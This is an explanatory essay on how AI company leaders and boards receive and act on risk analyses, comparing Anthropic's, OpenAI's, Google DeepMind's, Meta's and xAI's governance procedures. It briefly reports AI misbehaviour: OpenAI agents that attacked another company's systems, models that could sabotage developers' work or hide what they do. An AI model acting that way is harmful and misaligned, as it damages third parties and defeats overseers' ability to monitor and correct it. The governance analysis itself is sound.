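# How executives and boards of AI companies engage with analysis of AI risk

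## What does it mean for a company's leaders to engage with risk analysis?

A risk analysis is a written assessment of how an AI system could cause severe harm, how likely that is, and what the company is doing about it. The system might, for example, help someone make biological weapons, attack computer networks, or sabotage the work its developers give it. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), write these analyses and say their senior people weigh them before deciding what to train and what to release. Checking that claim requires knowing who those people are, what documents reach them, and what evidence would show that a document had any effect.

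### Management and board

Management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, runs a company from day to day. The board of directors appoints and oversees management and holds final authority. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs many large US companies, a corporation's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to let others run the company, and at large companies they nearly always do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its principles of corporate governance that the board's main functions include guiding strategy, choosing the chief executive and reviewing how the company manages risk. NACD's *The Role of the Board vs. the Role of Management* (2022), a memo from a US association of company directors, repeats an old rule of thumb, "nose in, fingers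 out", which means that directors should watch the company closely but not manage it themselves.

Boards and executives can overlap, since a chief executive often also sits on the board. Some countries separate them more clearly, with a supervisory board of outsiders above a management board of executives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for either arrangement. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code assigns responsibility for risk separately to the management body "in its supervisory function" and "in its executive function".

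Directors get most of what they know about the company from the managers they are supposed to oversee. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* calls the difference between what management knows and what it presents to the board "information asymmetry". The usual worry is that managers can use this gap to pursue their own goals, as the MIT Industrial Liaison Program explains in its account of agency theory (the economics of people who act on behalf of others). The gap is probably wider at an AI company than at a retailer, because few people outside the evaluation team can interpret the most important test results.

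In *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017) argue that outside directors are useful because they know less than managers, who then have to account for their actions and explain what they would otherwise leave unsaid. This seems right, but only if directors ask questions and managers answer candidly. Directors can also request reports and use outside research to test management's assumptions, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Data Requests* (2025) points out.

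A board can also hand part of its work to a committee, a small group of directors with a defined task. Delaware law lets a committee exercise nearly all the board's powers, but not, for example, the power to change the company's bylaws. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes one such committee, the Safety and Security Committee. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it has authority, along with the full board, to delay a release. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives it a source of information besides the executives whose decisions it reviews.

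### The documents

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. It covers the whole company and every frontier model, meaning the most capable models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a designated staff member propose changes to it, and the board approves them.

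A system card accompanies a single model. The developer's staff write it, largely for the public, to report the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's cards for its 2024 models, for instance, included results from red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave.

Risk Reports are Anthropic's invention and have a wider scope. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists write one every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public and some it uses only internally. They must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and gives the full text to at least 200 employees.

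A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board or regulator. The paper's illustrative sketch defines "safe enough" with a numerical threshold. It counts a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer must then use the test results to argue that the risk is below that threshold. This argument is the main difference from a system card, which can list results and leave readers to judge whether they show that the system is safe.

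Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers know how they go wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", where the document only confirms a conclusion already reached. In their field, a safety case starts with the design of the system and continues until its retirement. They complain that AI safety cases mostly argue for safety at the point of release. An argument that first appears when the product is finished can influence leaders' decision about the launch, but it comes too late to influence the design.

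### One finding on its way up

The following example is invented, but its steps follow Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports. In that procedure, specialists draft the report, colleagues comment on it, two executives decide, and the board usually hears about it afterwards.

Suppose a company's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended corporate network in more than half of its attempts. The evaluation team builds a simulated network and runs a new model against it 40 times, and the model gets in 10 times. An engineer then gives the model better tools, and in a second batch of 40 attempts it gets in 18 times, or 45%. The launch is two weeks away, so the team stops testing. The engineer records that the success rate was still rising.

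The draft report gives the figure as 45%, below the threshold of 50%. The drafters put the improvement between the two batches in an appendix. A colleague who reviews the draft reasonably objects that 40 attempts are too few to tell whether the true rate is below the threshold. With that many attempts, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The drafters add a sentence acknowledging "some uncertainty". Someone then writes in a two-page summary for the executives that the model crossed no threshold. The chief executive and the head of safety approve the launch. Five weeks later the directors receive a paper covering several models, with one line on this model.

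The finding changed from "we stopped before we found the limit" to "no threshold crossed", although nobody lied and every sentence in every document was true.

It could soften first during testing, because the team had to judge how hard to push the model. Real evaluators face the same difficulty. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out a threshold for models that can automate AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The wording could also soften it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of telling an audience that a risk will not happen 90% of the time, which may make it seem less likely than it is. "Below the threshold" has a similar effect here, while "nearly half of all attempts" would have had the opposite effect.

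The appendix is a subtler problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for finding documents that are coherent only because someone left things out. One is whether doubts are "acknowledged only locally but neutralised globally", which describes the appendix well. Another is whether the document represents dissenting experts or smooths over their disagreement. In the example, the reviewer's objection shrank to two words and then disappeared. Anthropic's written procedure guards against this loss by sending the internal feedback with the report to the executives and then to the board, but this helps only if an executive or board member reads the feedback.

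Delay caused separate harm. The tests finished too close to the launch for anyone to repeat them, and customers had been using the model for weeks by the time the directors heard about them. A director who spotted the problem at that meeting could have asked for new safeguards or a withdrawal, but it was too late to hold the model back.

### Four steps, and the evidence for each

A leader engages with a risk analysis by receiving it, reading it, understanding it and then letting it affect a decision. Different evidence is relevant to each step.

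| Step | What would count as evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | A distribution record, or minutes that list the document | Whether the leader opened it |
| Read | A marked-up copy, or testimony | Whether the leader followed the argument |
| Understand | The questions the leader asked; an explanation in the leader's own words | Whether it had any bearing on the decision |
| Act | A changed decision, or a new condition on a release, with the reason on record | Whether the analysis caused the change |

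Public evidence tends to fall near the top of the table, and it is often a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies on their written policies, gave the Emirati company G42 half marks for how it reports risk to senior management and the board. It quoted G42's commitment to share test results with a governance board and an executive committee at least every six months. That commitment, if kept, would mean that G42's executives receive the results, but it doesn't show what they do with them.

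Understanding is the hardest step to observe. Leaders' questions are useful evidence of it, because some are hard to ask without having followed the argument. In the invented example, the chief executive would have shown a good deal of understanding by asking what happened to the success rate when the model got better tools, but almost none by asking whether everybody was comfortable.

Barrett and colleagues want something more systematic. They argue that a well-made safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated text have weakened this connection. They want the decision-maker to demonstrate the ability to reason through the argument, explain it, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence weakened, challenge it, and revise it. Their proposed tests include defending the case without automated help and responding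 to a plausible but logically flawed piece of machine output. The proposal is at an early stage, and the team has not yet given the tests to anybody, though it has worked the proposal through for a fictional robotics company and for one book's argument about AI catastrophe.

Action is easier to see but easy to misread. A company may postpone a release because its servers are not ready and let the public believe it was being cautious. A leader may also study an analysis closely, agree with it and still proceed as planned, so an unchanged decision does not prove neglect. In both cases, the useful evidence is a written record of the reason, made at the time of the decision.

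Leaders can also skip reading the report and still respond well to its findings. Suppose the evaluation lead in the example had spent 20 minutes with the chief executive, explained that the success rate was still climbing, and obtained a two-week delay to finish the tests. The chief executive would have understood the finding and acted on it without reading the report. Reading it gives leaders an independent check on the briefer, which matters most when the briefer has a reason to want the launch.

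### How much does a leader need to know?

On one view, people who decide about catastrophic risks must know the argument in detail. Barrett and colleagues start from the position that a decision to deploy cannot be well justified without sufficient understanding, and that nobody can properly answer for a decision they did not understand. Ordinary standards for directors also support this view. The OECD wants board members to act "on a fully informed basis", and Saylor Academy's *The Board of Directors*, a textbook chapter, says directors have a duty to read the materials before a meeting and to question management until they are satisfied that everything significant has been raised. The invented example supports the view too, since the one fact that should have stopped the launch was in an appendix.

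On the other view, a leader's job is to choose good experts, make sure someone competent has checked their work, and judge a summary. No chief executive can master virology, network security and machine learning, and one who tried would do the rest of the job badly. Delaware corporate law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, from an open casebook for law students, explains that directors cannot be expected to verify every detail. The process Buhl and colleagues describe also divides the work among specialists who build the argument, reviewers who challenge it and leaders who decide.

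Both sides accept limits on their positions. Lawyers who defend reliance want it to be "eyes open", in the words of Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, which tells directors to assess their advisers' qualifications and then examine the work product. Barrett and colleagues accept what they call "warranted deference": a decision-maker may leave part of the argument to others, as long as she understands its role and can explain why she trusts the people who made it. They would also have her list what she does not understand and note whether the decision depends on each item.

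The disagreement is therefore about how a leader can tell which details a decision depends on. The chief executive in the example didn't need to know how the engineers built the simulated network, only that the success rate was still rising when they stopped. A two-page summary could easily have included that. But he had seen only the summary, so he could not have known it was missing unless someone who had read the full report told him.

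## What do AI companies say their leaders will review and approve?

Several AI companies have published procedures for deciding who gets a risk analysis and who acts on it. These procedures use four verbs that are easy to confuse: share, brief, review and approve. When a company shares a report with its directors, it sends them the document. When it briefs them, somebody tells them about the findings and chooses what to leave out. A reviewer examines the analysis but may have no power to stop a decision. Only approval holds a decision back, because the company has promised not to go ahead without it. But a person can approve a report after seeing only a summary, as the chief executive did in the invented example.

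### Anthropic's ordinary procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the company's promises. That version was probably still current on 12 November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the latest entry on the company's policy page was the August Risk Report.

Anthropic has specialists draft the Risk Report and asks their colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults some trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may revise the report in response. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, for "final review and approval". These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop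 or release models.

After approving the report, they must "promptly share" it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy sets no deadline. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can appoint four of its seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

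On a plain reading, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree, which would give the officer a veto. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them and does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure it has enough resources and settles questions about its meaning. These duties would be hard to carry out without knowing the analysis well, so the role may be the policy's best assurance that at least one senior person reads the whole report. However, the officer also runs the process that produces the reports they judge.

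The company does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so many launches fall between reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy includes a step for sending Risk Reports to the board, but no matching step for these single-model analyses. For a launch between reports, the clearest safeguard is the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions.

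The next Risk Report must then discuss whether any decisions to start using such models internally still seem reasonable, given what the company has learned since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on the review that takes place before internal deployment, and another titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

The Trust's position improved in April 2026, when version 3.2 formalised regular briefings for the trustees and gave the Trust some control over outside reviews of the reports. Anthropic lists model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses among the briefing subjects. A briefing, unlike a document, lets trustees ask questions, but it also makes them depend on whoever gives it. Trustees who doubt a briefing can check it against the full report and the internal criticism, which they also receive.

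In the policy, Anthropic makes no equivalent promise to brief the board on these subjects, though directors presumably hear about them at board meetings. It commits mainly to sending them the Risk Reports, a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and quarterly updates on reports that someone may have broken the policy.

The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. This power gives directors influence over later decisions, because the policy's definitions determine which findings count as alarming. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions changed the threshold for models that automate AI research. In the July revision, for example, the company clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much.

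Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, the board had the more technical job of approving the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. That reason is believable, and the change shows that a board's formal role can shrink for ordinary operational reasons.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. Such a review could show that the directors received a report but not that they understood it, and Anthropic says the review will not focus on "substantive outcomes".

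### When Anthropic's board and Trust must approve

Both the board and the Trust, not just executives, must explicitly approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

For example, suppose two competitors already sell models that are good at breaking into computer networks. Anthropic's specialists expect criminals to use those models to shut down 100 hospitals next year, or 104 if Anthropic releases a model of similar ability with better safeguards. (These numbers are invented.) The absolute risk is high, but Anthropic's release would add only four shutdowns. The specialists could argue that holding the model back would prevent very little harm while depriving everyone else of a useful product.

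That argument can be correct, but all three companies can use it at once. Each can point out that criminals would switch to the other two models if it withdrew its own, so all three models stay on the market, although together they cause a great deal of harm.

Anthropic therefore requires more from a report that relies even partly on this argument if the company has determined that the risk from the whole industry is high. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the conclusion, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is small.

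There is a reasonable case for involving directors at this point and not earlier. Most directors have little to add on technical questions, such as whether a test was long enough. But boards exist to decide questions about a company's purpose, including whether it should contribute to a danger because others are already doing so.

But the rule has weaknesses. Anthropic does not define a "major role", and the policy leaves judgment calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. So one of the two people who would otherwise decide can also determine whether the directors get a vote. A director who disagrees would find out only after the decision, when the report arrives. It is also unclear whether a launch has to wait for the board and the Trust, because what they approve is the Risk Report, which can cover models already on sale.

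The rule also gives a cautious assessment more scrutiny than an optimistic one. If the specialists conclude that the absolute risk is high, the company will probably need the marginal argument, and the report goes to the board for approval. If they conclude that the risk is low, two executives can approve it. An overly optimistic assessment will therefore tend not to need the board's approval. The directors will still receive it with the internal feedback, and one of them might spot the mistake, but the company doesn't have to wait for that.

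Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, suggest a simpler rule: Anthropic could require its board to sign off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would add relatively little burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable.

Anthropic's current rule leaves the approval of Risk Reports with executives rather than the board, even when the company meets its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Zinner, whose newsletter article has a bot as co-author, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the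 threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more ambitious security and monitoring, and can trigger an outside review if a report is heavily redacted.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In principle, a finding that the measures were not ready would have required the company to stop until they were, without anyone weighing costs and benefits. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

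Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. It argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

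Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such an incentive can affect the quality of the analysis that leaders receive. A company that can acknowledge a high risk and still go ahead has less reason to describe the risk as low.

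Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards match theirs. It admits that it will often not know enough about other companies to tell whether either promise applies.

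Anthropic's executives can still pause whenever they like, as the company clarified in version 3.1 after readers asked. But permission to pause is much weaker than a duty to do so. Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he argues that the industry needs to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

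Critics object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, a concern Williams and Freund share. They argue that breaking the old pledge would have caused a public scandal, and possibly government intervention, whereas publishing a report that describes a high risk and justifies the release anyway will not. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse.

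It is unclear how firmly the pledge ever bound Anthropic. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge to be unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct that impression. But they had doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it would not have kept.

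I find it hard to disagree with that conclusion, but it makes it much more important that the executives understand the report. Under the old pledge, they had to accept a finding and follow a rule (or invoke the footnote). Now they have to decide for themselves whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

### OpenAI's advisory group and management's override

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, staff prepare one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are not good enough.

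The group's conclusion is advice. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision for management on whether to approve or reject it, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Management also appoints the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's management can override the company's safety experts, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommended removing in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its index gives companies letter grades on their safety practices. In the 2025 editions, a small panel of outside experts decided the grades using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. This method is suited to comparing promises, including overrides written into published policies, but less suited to finding out whether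 management has ever used one. The institute is also not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training the most powerful models.

The recommendation has some merit, because the people most likely to notice a problem are in the advisory group, and the person who can overrule them is also responsible for the company's revenue. But management could get around a binding vote by appointing more agreeable members. A binding vote would also make it harder to hold the chief executive responsible for a bad release, since the experts would have approved it. A compromise would be to let management overrule the group only if, before the release, it sends the board the group's recommendation and its own written reasons for overruling it. The directors would then know about the disagreement in time to act on it.

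If Anthropic does require approval from both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the officer alone can block a report, which even OpenAI's whole advisory group cannot do.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after a July incident in which its AI agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists the company's safety posts, shows no new framework between 7 October and 9 November.

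Some of the changes appeared in other documents first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a requirement would partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases come too late. It would also create many more decisions that someone would have to be available to make.

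OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. "May" could reflect that minor decisions don't need senior attention, which would be sensible. But it makes the promise weak, because OpenAI could release a model without consulting either body and still comply with that sentence.

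### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that these three companies published in 2025 are less specific about people. Later revisions may have changed who decides.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case. The company's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release only after an appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. Examples of such bodies in the February 2025 version include the laboratory's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

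Google promises approval before release, which is more than Anthropic normally promises its directors. But the approval comes from councils inside the company, which are not committees of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how independent these councils are from the people who want the launch. Google can also choose which council decides, because it promises only that the "appropriate" one will.

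Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, describes a similar sequence but names fewer of those involved. Teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and reviewers from several disciplines examine the assessment as needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. The framework sets some limits on that team's decisions. Meta promises to stop development if a model's risk is "critical" and cannot be reduced, and not to release a model if its risk is "high". These limits resemble the pledge that Anthropic has since dropped, and they leave leaders less discretion, provided that the assessment puts the model at the right level.

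xAI, the maker of Grok, relied more on numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set targets for test results, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test set. It planned to assign "risk owners" to areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. A numerical target is easy for a busy executive to understand, and it is harder to soften on the way up than a phrase like "some uncertainty". It does nothing to reveal whether the test was any good, however, and a risk owner is a person responsible for managing a risk, who may or may not have the authority to stop a release.

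The table compares these promises, using the 2025 frameworks for every company except Anthropic. "Dissent attached" means that staff objections must go with the analysis to the people who make or oversee the decision.

| Framework | Who receives the analysis | Who must approve | When the board comes in | Dissent attached? | Must anyone read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | After the decision | Yes | Not explicitly; the two executives must "review" it |
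| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The same people | The board and Trust as well | Before the report has full approval; unclear whether before a launch | Yes | Not explicitly |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, then management | Chief executive or a delegate | Committee oversees decisions | Not specified | Not explicitly; the advisory group must review it |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | The same body, before general release | Not specified | Not specified | Not explicitly; the body must judge the safety case |
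| Meta | Reviewers, then a leadership team | The leadership team, before release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified beyond the risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

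## Do the leaders of AI companies read long safety analysis?

Some leaders of AI companies probably do read long safety analysis, but nobody outside the companies can say which ones or how carefully. No major AI company appears to publish records of what its executives and directors have read or which briefings they attended. The public evidence consists of promises to send leaders documents, a few remarks in court, and essays that leaders have written.

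The lack of public records is weak evidence that leaders neglect long safety analysis. Companies in most industries keep board papers and minutes private, and a risk analysis can contain details that would help an attacker. The public record would look the same whether a director had read all of Anthropic's Risk Reports or none of them.

### What leaders have said and signed

Sworn testimony could show whether a particular leader reads long safety analysis, but the testimony available so far is weak evidence. In spring 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he knew anything about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes similar documents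 called model cards, so his answer may suggest that he pays them little attention. But he was answering a hostile lawyer about a competitor's document, which he had no duty to read. A question about one of xAI's own model cards would have been more revealing.

The judge had also told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). That instruction probably limited what the case could reveal about how leaders handle safety analysis.

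There is better evidence about leaders' access to safety analysis than about whether they read it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and sits on the non-profit foundation's board but not the for-profit company's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives him "full observation rights" at the for-profit board's meetings and access to the information that board gets about safety decisions. He can therefore receive the analysis, and his training should help him follow it, but the agreement doesn't show how much of it he reads.

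Leaders' own writing is better evidence of what they know. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay on slowing the industry down. The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper with others on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement. These people very likely know why AI might be dangerous and could follow a risk analysis if they read one.

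But the general argument changes little from one model to the next, while a report on a particular model depends on details such as how long the tests ran and which safeguards failed. The chief executive in the invented example could have published an excellent essay on AI and cyberattacks on the day he approved the launch, without knowing that the model's success rate was still rising. Leaders who know the argument well may even be more likely to skip a report, because they expect to find little new in it. A leader's name on a jointly written paper is also better evidence that the leader agrees with its conclusions than that the leader did the work.

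Of the three, Amodei has the clearest reason to read Anthropic's reports, since he has to approve them.

### How long the reading takes

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. At an assumed 400 words a page, the report has about 74,000 words. Reading it without a break would take 5.2 hours at 238 words a minute, roughly the average for adults reading English non-fiction.

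That estimate could be too high if charts and tables fill many of the pages, but it is more likely too low, because people read technical arguments slowly and reread them. The advisory firm Board Intelligence, which sells tools for preparing board papers, uses a slower rate. Van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters* puts the rate at 30 pages an hour at most for a reader who already knows the subject. At that rate, the report takes 6.2 hours.

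If one report comes out every three to six months, reading them all would take roughly 10 to 25 hours a year. That is a small share of a chief executive's time, so being too busy would be a poor excuse for not reading them.

Outside directors are in a harder position. Van Gaver's research, done with Cambridge Judge Business School, found that board members spend just under four hours reading the papers for a meeting. A director who spent all of that time on the August report would reach around page 120 and have no time left for the budget or the rest of the agenda. The four-hour figure is shaky, however, because the survey had only 50 respondents and mostly measures what company secretaries believe about directors' reading. Company secretaries, who organise board meetings and circulate the papers, made up 72% of respondents, while non-executive directors made up only 10%.

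The length of board papers is easier to establish, because the people who answer these surveys often compile the papers. Gearing-Bell's *Board reporting* describes research drawing on 1,857 people at 1,676 organisations. The average set of papers ran to 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019, and the number of meetings rose by 34%. If both averages apply to the same boards, directors received about 70% more pages in 2025 than in 2019. The research also found little confidence that directors read the papers in full. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* gives an average of 294 pages for companies with a turnover above £500 million, and a total of nearly 600 pages a month at the largest companies when committee papers are included.

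| Reading | Pages | Hours at 30 pages an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | 186 | 6.2 |
| Average papers for one board meeting, 2025 | 220 | 7.3 |
| The same, at companies with turnover above £500 million | 294 | 9.8 |
| Board and committee papers for a month, largest companies | Nearly 600 | Nearly 20 |

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows how long their board papers are. Board Intelligence also has a commercial interest in finding that papers are too long. Still, on these figures, a director of a large AI company who receives a Risk Report on top of ordinary papers has far more than they can read in four hours.

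Risk reporting is one reason board papers have grown longer. In van Gaver's survey, 88% of the sets of papers that had grown contained more material on risk, and 92% contained more on compliance and regulation. A company that responds to each new danger with another report may make its directors less likely to read any of them.

The August report is also difficult. thezvi reads such reports regularly and is glad that Anthropic publishes them, but he called this one "a rough one to fully get through" and apologised in advance for any misreadings. Among other things, he still noticed that the report relies heavily on the claim that current models are probably bad at hiding what they do, and that it states that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A director who knew only the overall risk rating would have no reason to ask about that claim.

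Short accounts can also get basic facts wrong. SiliconANGLE's article, published the day the report came out, described two categories of risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post by someone who had worked through the argument, lists three: models acting against their developers' intentions, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

### Senators and the Iraq estimate

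The best-known evidence on whether powerful people read long risk assessments comes from the US Senate, which voted on 11 October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq. Ten days earlier, senators had gained access to a classified National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. It was 92 pages long, about half the length of Anthropic's August report, and would have taken roughly three hours to read.

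The Washington newspaper The Hill later contacted all 69 senators who had voted and were still in office, as well as former senators. Its article *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* lists 22 who said they had read the whole document before the vote. The offices of 38 said the senator had not read it all or could not recall, and the other 36 declined to comment or did not reply.

The true number may be much smaller than 22. A former senior intelligence staffer in Congress told the newspaper it was certainly below 10. The Washington Post had reported in 2004 that only six senators read the estimate, citing logs that readers had to sign, but the Senate Intelligence Committee later said no such record existed. One senator, John Edwards, told a campaign audience that he had read it and then took that back. By then it was embarrassing to have skipped the estimate, so senators had a reason to misremember.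 For the same reason, an AI executive's recollection of having read a report would be unreliable once something had gone wrong.

Many of the senators who skipped the estimate thought they had a good substitute. John Kerry said he had read the summary and got the rest "straight" from senior officials in the administration, which wanted authority for the war. An AI company's directors are in the same position when the executives briefing them want to launch.

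Some senators thought that more reading of the intelligence estimate would have changed the vote on the Iraq war. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote against the war. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, also voted against it, citing dissents in the document from the State and Energy departments, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. But Pat Roberts read the same estimate and believed that Iraq had the weapons. Russ Feingold saw only a draft, attended the briefings, and still wasn't convinced that Iraq was an imminent threat.

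The estimate also relied on single sources, many of them biased in favour of an invasion, and its main conclusion about Iraq's weapons was wrong. A senator who read every page would have found the dissents but could not have corrected the evidence. The dissents were still worth finding, and they are the closest equivalent to the internal feedback that Anthropic sends to its board with each Risk Report.

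These numbers are a poor basis for predicting that a tenth or a fifth of AI company directors read what they receive. Each senator was one of a hundred and could assume that somebody else was reading. It would be harder for Anthropic's seven directors and two approving executives to skip a report unnoticed. Directors can also return to a report at the next meeting, whereas the senators had ten days before a single vote.

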